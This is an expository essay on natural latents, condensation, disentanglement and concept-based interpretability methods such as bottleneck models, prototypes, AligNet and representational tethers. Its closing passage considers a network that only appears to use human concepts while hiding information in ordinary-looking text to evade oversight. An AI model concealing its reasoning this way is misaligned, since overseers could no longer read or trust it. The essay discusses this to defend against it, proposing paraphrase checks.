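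Alfred Harwood and Jeremy Gillen worked through the proof to learn its methods and found a fatal flaw after about 20 hours. With Lorell's help, they showed that the resampling step could increase the error without limit. In *Small Steps Towards Proving Stochastic → Deterministic Natural Latent* (2026), they report that they couldn't repair the proof but still believed the conjecture. The largest ratio they found for pairs of bits was about 1.82, and tens of hours of automated search over pairs of three-valued variables found no larger ratio. They suggested that an automated theorem prover might settle the question in a year or two.

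In August 2026, *Redux* announced Lorell's new proof of the conjecture that Harwood and Gillen had left open in January. Lorell had worked on it with language models for about a month. The proof covers any two observables with finitely many values, and puts C at 1,771. It is written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. A machine-checked proof can still establish something slightly different from what its author intended, but this one also settled a version of the conjecture that a reader had independently written in Lean before the announcement.

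The size of C is unsettled. By late August, readers had reported lowering it to 698 and then to 96, and one had reported a proof that it must be at least 1.948. The size matters in practice because, when the observables are two bits, either a constant latent or a copy of one observable always keeps the total error to 0.5 bits or less. A C of 1,771 therefore improves on that only when the stochastic errors total less than 0.0003 bits, and a C of 96 only when they total less than about 0.005 bits. Lorell also wants a simpler proof that shows how to construct the deterministic latent, because people can learn little from the present one.

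A stronger version of the conjecture has failed. It would have required the deterministic latent to explain at least as much of the dependence as the stochastic one, with only a bounded increase in redundancy error. Claude Opus 5 produced a counterexample, which a reader posted under the announcement. For the noisy copy, the counterexample is a latent that reveals X₁ 1% of the time and is otherwise blank. This latent explains slightly more of the dependence than a constant does, with a redundancy error of only 0.005 bits. Any deterministic function that explains as much has a redundancy error of at least 0.47 bits, about 100 times larger.

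### Condensation and the well-organised library

A natural latent is a single variable shared by all the observables under study. But some of a person's concepts apply to nearly everything she sees, and others to only a few things. Sam Eisenstat's *Condensation: a theory of concepts* (2025) deals with a whole system of latents.

Abram Demski's review, *Condensation* (2025), explains the idea with an information desk. The clerks answer questions from a fixed list using notebooks, each tagged with the questions it helps to answer. A visitor asks one or more questions at once, and a clerk must fetch every notebook tagged with any of them. The only aim is to minimize the total amount of text fetched. If each answer has its own notebook, a clerk fetches the same background material several times when a visitor asks related questions. If everything is in a single notebook, a clerk fetches text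 that a visitor with a simple question doesn't need. The best arrangement keeps shared material in shared notebooks and tags each one with exactly the questions it concerns.

Kirchner's *Elementary condensation* (2026) gives a small example. A coin flip chooses the topic, animals or tools, and three words are then drawn independently from two on that topic, such as "cat" and "dog" for animals. The topic is one bit of information, and each word adds one more. The table compares three ways to store this information.

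| Question | Each word stored whole | Topic stored once, tagged for all three words | Topic tagged only for words 2 and 3 | Fewest bits possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What is word 1? | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| What are words 1 and 2? | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| What are words 2 and 3? | 4 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| What are all three words? | 6 | 4 | 5 | 4 |

Only the arrangement that stores the topic once, with all three tags, reaches the minimum for every question. The arrangement with missing tags includes the right concept but gives it too narrow a scope, so the notebook for word 1 has to repeat the topic.

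In the mathematical version, the notebooks are latent variables and the answers are given variables X₁ to Xₙ. If Λ_B is the latent tagged with the set of questions B, the cost of a set of questions A is

cost(A) = Σ H(Λ_B | all latents whose tags include B and more),

where the sum covers every B that overlaps A. The entropies are conditional because a clerk who fetches a specialised notebook also fetches the more general ones needed to understand it. The cost can never be less than H(X_A), the information in the answers themselves. A condensation is perfect if the two are equal for every set of questions.

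Eisenstat proves that any two perfect condensations of the same variables must correspond. For any set of tags, all the latents in one system whose tags include that set jointly determine the latents in the other whose tags include it, and vice versa. An approximate version of the result covers systems that come close to the minimum.

According to Eisenstat's *Research directions in condensation* (2026), individual latents should match one to one if both systems are nearly perfect and their latents apply to sufficiently different sets of variables. If the sets are too similar, each latent in one system depends on a small group of latents in the other. For example, one person might summarise a random walk, which goes up or down one step at a time, by its position at the halfway point, then at the quarter points, and so on. Another might divide the walk at slightly different times. None of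 their variables match exactly, but a few of one person's positions nearly determine each of the other's.

A natural latent gives a simple condensation. If Λ is natural across X₁ and X₂, one notebook tagged for both can hold Λ, and two more can each hold the remaining information about one observable. Answering a question about X₁ then requires reading H(Λ) + H(X₁ | Λ) bits, which equals H(X₁) because X₁ determines Λ. Mediation ensures that a question about both requires only H(X₁, X₂) bits. Condensation can also store private details and concepts shared by only some of the variables.

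Wentworth and Lorell's theorem requires only Alice to choose her latent carefully, and Bob can use any mediator, however badly organised. Eisenstat's theorem requires both systems to be well organised, but it covers many concepts at once. According to Demski, Eisenstat considers Wentworth's theory too objective and prefers to explain agreement between minds without assuming a single correct description of the world. Demski points out that Eisenstat's own mathematics doesn't reflect this preference, since it gives conditions under which one set of latents is correct, apart from relabelling.

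Good condensations don't always exist. Let X₁ and X₂ be independent random bits, and let X₃ record whether they differ. Any two of these variables are independent, so no pair shares any information to put in a common notebook. But any two determine the third, so all three together contain only 2 bits. With a separate notebook for each variable, a visitor who asks about all three must read 3 bits. Storing only X₁ and X₂ reduces this to 2, but then a visitor who asks only about X₃ must read 2 bits instead of 1.

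Demski also questions how realistic the theory is. It counts the text that clerks fetch but not the work of using it, and it isn't obvious that people store knowledge under fixed tags. The assumption that visitors ask several questions at once is also hard to justify except by the results it makes possible. If visitors always asked one question at a time, a separate notebook for each question would be enough.

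### What the assumptions leave out

A machine and its users may not meet the conditions of these theorems. Alice and Bob have to agree on the probabilities of X₁ and X₂, though they can disagree about anything else. But a machine that is useful because it predicts better than people will often disagree with them about those observations. The error bound allows for imperfect mediation and redundancy, but Wentworth and Lorell assume that the predictions match exactly.

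Alice and Bob also have to divide the observations in the same way. In the example of the two cameras, the observations are S from one picture, S from the other, and the noise bits N₁ and N₂. "Tree" is a natural latent if the observations are grouped by picture. If both copies of S go in one group and both noise bits in the other, the groups are independent and a constant mediates between them. "Tree" is then no longer a natural latent, although the observations haven't changed. Wentworth and Lorell usually picture the two observables as separated in space or time, which would make some divisions more natural than others, but their theorem doesn't specify the division.

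Even when a translating function exists, it may be impossible to compute in practice. Suppose Bob's latent is X₁ encrypted with a modern public-key system. The encrypted version still determines X₁, so it is a mediator and must also determine Alice's natural latent. But without Bob's private key, nobody could work out the value of Alice's latent from it in a reasonable time. A trained network probably wouldn't encrypt its concepts, since later layers have to use them. But the theorem doesn't rule out milder versions of the problem, and its proof gives no method for finding the function. Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge that agents would still have to work out which words refer to which natural latents.

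The theorems also can't distinguish concepts that coincide in the observations. In the earlier example of the woman who judges strangers' happiness from photographs, one photograph leaves about 0.6 bits of uncertainty about whether a person is happy. If she had two albums of 20 photographs each, either one would nearly always be enough to tell, so happiness would be very close to a natural latent between the albums. So would "has a face that usually smiles", which is almost the same variable across these albums. The two differ only after the injection that locks every face in a smile. A guarantee based on ordinary photographs therefore doesn't show which of the two a machine will pursue when it can change people's faces.

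In *Natural Abstractions* (2023), Lawrence Chan, Leon Lang and Erik Jenner criticised Wentworth's earlier theory on related grounds. They objected that his definitions depended on the choice of variables, and that his theorems were about infinite limits although people form abstractions from finite observations. The theorems also left out how a mind encodes its abstractions, and several central claims had no proof. They wanted more precise statements and more experiments.

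The 2025 paper is a partial answer. Its theorem is stated explicitly, and its error bounds apply to finite systems, as Carol's coin shows. But it assumes that the agents agree on the choice of variables, and it doesn't address encoding. It also doesn't prove the hypothesis's central claim, that different minds will learn natural latents. Wentworth and Lorell give only an informal argument for this. A natural latent is the smallest variable that mediates between the observables, so it suits a system that has to make predictions through a narrow channel. It is also the largest variable that every observable reveals, so it suits a system that mustn't depend on any single input. Whether ordinary training imposes either requirement strongly enough for a network to learn natural latents is an empirical question.

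### A first test on networks

Kirchner tested the condensation score on small language models. He extracted features from their activations using a sparse autoencoder, principal component analysis (PCA, which finds the directions along which activations vary most), and random directions as a control. He turned each feature into a yes-or-no variable and tagged it with the word positions it correlated with. He then measured how many bits the features saved compared with storing each word separately.

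On artificial data with seven planted concepts, the autoencoder's features achieved 86% of the possible saving, well ahead of the other two methods. They scored best when each feature was active 15% of the time, as often as the planted concepts occurred. The autoencoder also did best on the opening words of children's stories, both in a four-layer model and in GPT-2 small, though by smaller margins. One of its features responded to "once upon a time there was a".

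PCA did better on a task where the model had to recognise when one of 50 words was repeated. The autoencoder had four features and assigned each to a single word, so each was active 2% of the time and carried only 0.14 bits. Each PCA feature covered about a fifth of the words, which allows up to 0.72 bits. The score therefore depends both on whether a method's features relate to the concept and on whether they have the same form as it. On random passages from the web, no method saved more than about 0.1 bits. Kirchner thinks this may be because he tagged concepts by word position, which means little in a passage that starts at a random point.

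These experiments tested the score as a way to rank methods, but they didn't test Eisenstat's claim that good condensations agree. Kirchner proposes to test it by training two autoencoders from different starting weights and comparing the concepts they find. Paulo and Belrose found that such autoencoders can learn quite different features, which is discouraging. But they didn't measure how well the autoencoders condensed the data. The autoencoders could also have divided the same information into different features, which Eisenstat's theorem allows.

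## Can a network be trained to form human concepts?

Developers choose a network's data, its design and what its training rewards, and they can use all three to push it towards human concepts instead of waiting to see whether it learns natural latents by itself. Data alone isn't enough, however much of it they have.

### Why unlabelled data can't settle it

Many researchers hoped that a network could learn concepts such as size and brightness just by processing pictures. They assumed that a few independent factors generate each picture, and wanted a network with one latent variable for each factor. Changing an object's size would then change only one variable. Researchers call such a representation disentangled. *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (Locatello, Bauer and colleagues, 2018) proved that no method can guarantee a disentangled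 representation from unlabelled data alone.

Their proof constructs a rival set of factors that explains the pictures equally well. If size and brightness are independent, and each is equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1, we can convert each value to the point with the same rank on a standard normal (bell-shaped) curve, so that 0.5 becomes 0 and 0.84 becomes 1. We can then rotate the pair by about 53 degrees and convert the results back. Two independent standard normal variables have the same joint distribution after any rotation, so the new factors are also independent and evenly distributed between 0 and 1.

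| Picture | Size, brightness | On the normal curve | After rotation | New factors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50, 0.50 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0.50, 0.50 |
| B | 0.50, 0.84 | 0, 1 | −0.8, 0.6 | 0.21, 0.73 |
| C | 0.84, 0.50 | 1, 0 | 0.6, 0.8 | 0.73, 0.79 |

Pictures A and B differ only in brightness, but both new factors change. A program that starts from the new factors could undo the conversion and then draw exactly as before, so it would produce the same pictures equally often. This means nobody can tell from the pictures alone, however many there are, which factors are the intended ones, and a network that separates one set must mix up the other. The construction works for two or more independent factors with any continuous distributions, and it can use any of infinitely many rotations.

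The theorem is about arbitrary data, but *A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020) points out that real data may have structure that leads a model to the intended factors anyway. Locatello and colleagues tested for this by training more than 12,000 models, using six methods on seven sets of simple images. The method explained only 37% of the variation in how well the models separated the factors. Method and penalty strength together explained 59%, and the random seed accounted for the rest.

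Some models did well, but the researchers found no reliable way to identify them without labels. They chose the settings that had worked best on one dataset by one measure of disentanglement. On a different dataset and measure, a model with these settings did at least as well as a randomly chosen one in only 54.9% of trials.

### Comparing classes

A model's latent variables are identifiable if the data and the assumptions determine them, up to harmless changes such as relabelling. Researchers can restore identifiability by adding assumptions, for example that objects in a picture never overlap. They can also add information, such as the order of frames in a video or the knowledge that two pictures share a factor. *Nonparametric Identification of Latent Concepts* (Zheng, Xie and Zhang, 2025) presents a method that learns from pictures with class labels such as "shark" or "wolf", but without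 labels for concepts such as "has fur".

They assume that each picture is x = f(z), where z lists the strengths of the concepts and f is an unknown smooth function that loses no information. Some concepts depend on the class, while others, such as lighting, don't. The table shows which concepts go with which class. It follows the pattern of their main example, with animals added for illustration.

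| Concept | Shark | Rabbit | Wolf | Beaver |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| lives in water | yes | no | no | yes |
| has fur | no | yes | yes | yes |
| hunts | yes | no | yes | no |

The main condition is structural diversity. For every concept, at least one class must have it, and the classes that lack it must between them have all the other concepts. "Lives in water" meets this condition because the shark lives in water, while the wolf doesn't but has fur and hunts. "Has fur" meets it because the wolf has fur, while the shark doesn't but lives in water and hunts. "Hunts" meets it because the shark hunts, while the beaver doesn't but lives in water and has fur.

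Suppose a model reproduces the pictures of every class in the right proportions, using no more links between classes and concepts than really exist. Zheng and colleagues prove that each of its class-dependent latents then satisfies

ẑᵢ = hᵢ(z_π(i)),

where ẑᵢ is the model's latent, π reorders the concepts and hᵢ is a reversible function. Each latent therefore matches exactly one true concept, although its scale may be different or reversed. The theorem also requires concepts to be independent once the class is known, enough variation in the data, and in effect unlimited data. It doesn't name the concepts, so someone still has to look at the pictures to discover that a latent means "has fur".

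Without the beaver, the condition fails for "hunts", because the only animal that doesn't hunt is the rabbit, which doesn't live in water either. A weaker theorem, based on comparing pairs of classes, still separates the other two concepts, but the model's latent for "hunts" might contain some of "lives in water". Zheng and colleagues give the example of dog breeds defined only by features they share, such as barking and being furry. No comparison of the breeds could separate those features.

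In simulations that met the conditions, the learned latents matched the true concepts better than in simulations that didn't. The researchers also varied individual latents in a model trained on pictures of clothing, and saw a pullover's sleeve length, torso length and shoulder width change separately. In a model trained on faces, some concepts remained mixed. Nobody has a list of true concepts for real photographs, so the evidence from the clothing and face models depends on how the researchers interpreted the pictures.

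### Making the network name its concepts first

When people know which concepts they want a network to learn, they can label training examples with them. A concept bottleneck model, which Koh and colleagues introduced in 2020, predicts named concepts from the input and then computes its answer from those concepts alone. It usually learns from examples labeled with both the concepts and the answer.

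For example, a model might identify ducks from two concepts, each scored 1 if present and 0 if absent:

p(duck) = σ(−3 + 2 × webbed feet + 4 × flat bill),

where σ is the function that turns a probe's score into a probability. In one photograph, reeds hide part of a duck's bill. The model detects webbed feet but no flat bill, so its score is −1 and it gives a 27% probability of a duck. A person who can make out the bill changes "flat bill" from 0 to 1. The score rises to 3 and the probability to 95%, with no change to the photograph or the model's weights.

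*Foundations of Interpretable Models* (Barbiero, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes this kind of correction from setting a concept to a chosen value, whether or not that value is correct, to measure how the concept affects the answer. With an ordinary network, a researcher must first find where the concept is stored. A bottleneck model has a labelled place for it, but the number there may contain information beyond the labelled concept.

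### Leakage

Many bottleneck models pass on probabilities instead of a firm yes or no, which leaves room for hidden information. Suppose a model must tell ducks from gulls, but "webbed feet" is its only concept. Both birds have webbed feet, so the concept can't help. However, the model could learn to give ducks a score of 0.9 and gulls 0.8. Both scores count as "yes", and the final step can separate the birds with

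p(duck) = σ(100 × (webbed feet − 0.85)),

which gives 99.3% for ducks and 0.7% for gulls. This is leakage. It also makes corrections unsafe. If a person confirms that a gull has webbed feet by changing 0.8 to 1, the model becomes almost certain that the gull is a duck.

One way to express the amount of leakage is as conditional mutual information,

I(Ĉ; Y | C),

where Ĉ stands for the model's concept scores, Y for the correct answer and C for the true concepts. It measures how much the scores reveal about the answer to someone who already knows the true concepts. In the example it is 1 bit if ducks and gulls are equally common, because the scores identify the bird and the true concept reveals nothing.

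This quantity is hard to estimate when a model has many concepts with continuous scores. A cruder test is to round every score to 0 or 1 and measure how much accuracy falls. In this example, accuracy would fall from 100% to 50%. But rounding also removes legitimate uncertainty, such as doubt about a half-hidden bill, so a drop in accuracy doesn't always mean leakage.

Training encourages leakage most when the list of concepts is incomplete. Barbiero and colleagues express this incompleteness as I(Y; C) < I(Y; X), meaning the concepts contain less information about the answer than the input does. Designers can add more concepts, accept a loss of accuracy, or let some information bypass the concepts through a side channel. A side channel makes the extra information explicit, but the concepts alone then no longer explain the answer.

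### A consistent translation with two meanings swapped

A model can pass a strict consistency test even though two of its concepts have the wrong names. For Barbiero and colleagues, a model is interpretable to a person if translating the model's answer gives the same result as translating its concepts and letting the person work out the answer:

τ( m(c) ) = h( τ(c) ).

Here c lists the model's concepts, m is the model's reasoning, h is the person's reasoning, and τ is the translation. The test resembles the one for causal abstraction, but it doesn't require interventions.

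In their example, the model's concepts have Latin names. *Nulla* should mean "zero", *unum* should mean "one", and *par* should mean "even". The model has learned to use *nulla* for one and *unum* for zero, and the translation swaps them back.

| | Model's concepts | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Model, shown a zero | *nulla*: no, *unum*: yes | *par*: yes |
| After translation | one: no, zero: yes | even: yes |

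A person who is told "zero" also concludes "even", so the two routes agree. But anyone who reads the Latin labels with a dictionary will think the model saw a one. Barbiero and colleagues call this a reasoning shortcut, which can arise whenever the data fit more than one assignment of meanings. They suggest using a probe to find which variable responds to zeros, then relabelling it.

More varied tasks can sometimes reveal that a network has swapped two concepts. Suppose a network reads two handwritten digits and a fixed program adds them. If every training example contains one 0 and one 1, a network that reads each digit as the other still gets the right total, since 1 + 0 = 0 + 1. A pair of zeros reveals the mistake, because the network reads them as two 1s and the program returns 2 instead of 0.

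Training with concept labels would also prevent this swap. But the labels can only be used to check whether the model gives the right concept for the labelled pictures, not what evidence it uses. A "has stripes" score could depend on a background that often appears behind striped animals.

### Concepts with pictures attached

In *Prototype-Grounded Concept Models for Verifiable Concept Alignment*, Colamonaco, Debot and colleagues (2026) try to make this evidence visible. Their model learns a limited set of prototypes, each a small picture with a list of concepts. For example, a prototype might pair a picture of blond hair with the concepts "blond hair" and "wavy hair". The model divides a photograph into parts, matches each part to the most similar prototype and copies that prototype's concepts. It then computes its answer from these concepts.

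A person can read the full list of prototypes and look for any whose picture doesn't fit its concepts. If only two prototypes have the concept "red", "red" means "looks like the first picture or the second" for this model. The model converts each concept to a yes or no, which prevents leakage through the scores. Colamonaco and colleagues also make it recompute each prototype's internal code from the prototype's picture, so the code can't contain anything the picture lacks. Halfway through training, they replace the learned pictures with the closest real image parts.

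They compared the model with a standard concept bottleneck and an ordinary network. The tasks included adding two coloured digits, classifying faces and identifying bird species. The table gives accuracy in per cent, using balanced accuracy for the concepts.

| Model | Digits, concepts | Digits, answer | Faces, concepts | Faces, answer | Birds, concepts | Birds, answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
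| Ordinary network | – | 99.2 | – | 84.7 | – | 64.5 |
| Concept bottleneck | 99.2 | 99.6 | 81.3 | 84.0 | 89.9 | 63.6 |
| Prototype-grounded | 99.2 | 99.7 | 78.5 | 83.0 | 90.0 | 63.4 |

The prototypes barely reduced accuracy on digits and birds, but on faces they lowered concept accuracy by 2.8 points and answer accuracy by 1 point. More prototypes generally improved accuracy but also give people more to check.

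To test whether people could repair the model, the researchers deliberately trained it on some wrong concept labels. It learned some bad prototypes, such as a picture of one digit labelled as another. People can fix these by editing the model's list of prototypes, which a standard bottleneck doesn't have. On the digit task, removing the bad prototypes raised concept accuracy from 92.9% to 96.9%, and correcting their labels raised it from 92.8% to 97.8%.

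The evidence that people can verify the concepts is weaker, since it consists mainly of example prototypes that Colamonaco and colleagues judged easy to recognise. People also can't see how the neural network matches pictures to prototypes, and it could match two pictures for a reason that no person would notice. Someone reading the list can therefore see which examples define "red", but not everything that the model will treat as similar to them.

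### Training on human judgements of similarity

Developers can also try to make a network's whole representation space more human-like without naming any concepts. Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues (2024) did this for vision models in *Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations across Abstraction Levels*. Google DeepMind (2025) announced in November 2025 that *Nature* had published the work.

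Existing vision models were fairly good at judging which dogs look alike, but worse at judging broad relations, such as the one between dogs and fish. In one model, pictures of lizards lay close to pictures of plants and fruit with similar colours, textures or backgrounds. The researchers wanted to correct this with human odd-one-out judgements, but had too few to retrain a large model directly.

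They therefore trained a teacher by taking a large vision model and learning a linear transformation, plus a constant shift, that made its similarities fit people's choices in the THINGS dataset. The teacher then chose the same odd one out as people in 61.7% of test cases. Disagreement among people limits any model to about 66.7%. They used the teacher's similarities to group the photographs in ImageNet, a much larger collection. They then drew sets of three photographs, usually with two more closely related than the third, and recorded the teacher's probability for each possible choice. Finally, they fine-tuned other vision models to give similar probabilities, using a Kullback–Leibler divergence as the penalty. They call the method AligNet.

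To test the results, the researchers collected new human judgements at three levels. Coarse questions used pictures from broadly different categories, fine questions used pictures from the same category, and boundary questions tested whether a model could tell where a category ends. The table shows how often the models chose the same picture as most people.

| Level | Before | After | Agreement among people |
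|---|---|---|---|
| Coarse | 36–57% | 66–69% | 62% |
| Fine | 46–63% | 59–63% | 66% |
| Boundary | 70–94% | up to 93% | 89% |

Scores can exceed the agreement among people because the models only have to match the majority, which is more predictable than any one person. The coarse judgements improved most, as the researchers had expected. The models also became uncertain about the same questions as people. On coarse questions, the correlation between a model's uncertainty and people's response times rose from between −0.01 and 0.18 to between 0.48 and 0.51.

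The fine-tuned models were also better at some practical tasks. Muttenthaler and colleagues trained simple classifiers on the models' representations, using one labelled picture per class. Accuracy improved in 32 of 40 combinations of model and dataset. It also improved for every model when the training and test pictures came from different subgroups of the same categories. On ImageNet-A, a set of ordinary photographs that networks often misclassify, accuracy rose by up to 9.5 percentage points.

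The method brought no improvement on eight of the 40 one-picture tests, and one model, DINOv1, was no better at fine judgements after training. The result for ViT-L on boundary questions is unclear, because its reported accuracy falls from 93.67% to 93.24%, but the text gives a relative improvement of 0.62%. The teacher may also pass on its own mistakes, and a majority vote hides differences between people's concepts. The models may still make some of the same choices as people for different reasons, as VGG-16 did.

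### Should developers constrain what a network can think?

AligNet changes which pictures a network treats as similar, but doesn't require it to express everything in human terms. A proposal for "representational tethers" goes further. During training, one translator would turn the network's activations h into ordinary text t, and another would turn the text back into activations h′. In symbols, training could minimise

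L = L_task + α‖h − h′‖² − β log p(t),

where L_task is the error on the network's main task, p(t) is the probability of the text under a model of human writing, and α and β set the strength of the two constraints. The first constraint rewards adequacy, which means that the text preserves what was in the activations. The second rewards fluency, which means that the text reads like something a person would write. A string of ones and zeros could be perfectly adequate but not fluent, while a sensible sentence on the wrong subject would be fluent but not adequate.

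Natural language autoencoders use a similar pair of translators to describe a model that has already been trained, whereas a tether would shape the network itself. The rebuilt activations could even replace the originals, so that later layers would lose anything the text left out. People could then read the network's intermediate steps and perhaps edit them. The natural abstraction hypothesis wouldn't have to be true for this to work, because training would impose human concepts even if the network wouldn't have formed them on its own.

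Training a network to use human concepts could make it less capable. On faces and birds, however, the standard bottleneck trailed an ordinary network's accuracy by less than one percentage point, and the prototype-grounded model trailed by less than two. AligNet often improved performance. But people already had useful concepts for these tasks. If AlphaZero had been constrained to human concepts, it might never have formed the chess ideas that it later taught to grandmasters, and competitors could gain an advantage by removing such a constraint. The text might also be too long or too dense to help, if one second of processing took an hour to read.

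Human-like or well-separated concepts do not always help a network. Locatello and colleagues found no reliable sign that more disentangled models needed fewer examples to learn a new task, although their models rarely disentangled the factors well. AligNet's gains are better evidence of a benefit, but they come from changing which things the network represents as similar, not from forcing information through named concepts.

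The other objection is that a tethered network might only appear to use human concepts. The two translators could both swap "red" and "blue", as in any round trip. Fluency makes some swaps harder, since people associate red flowers with romance more often than blue ones. But a capable network might still hide information in text that seems ordinary, and a stronger penalty would then encourage better concealment as well as clearer concepts. A small set of activations with known meanings could expose a simple swap. To find hidden information, developers could paraphrase the text, as researchers did with natural language autoencoders, or change one of its claims. They could then check whether the network's behaviour changes only when the meaning does.
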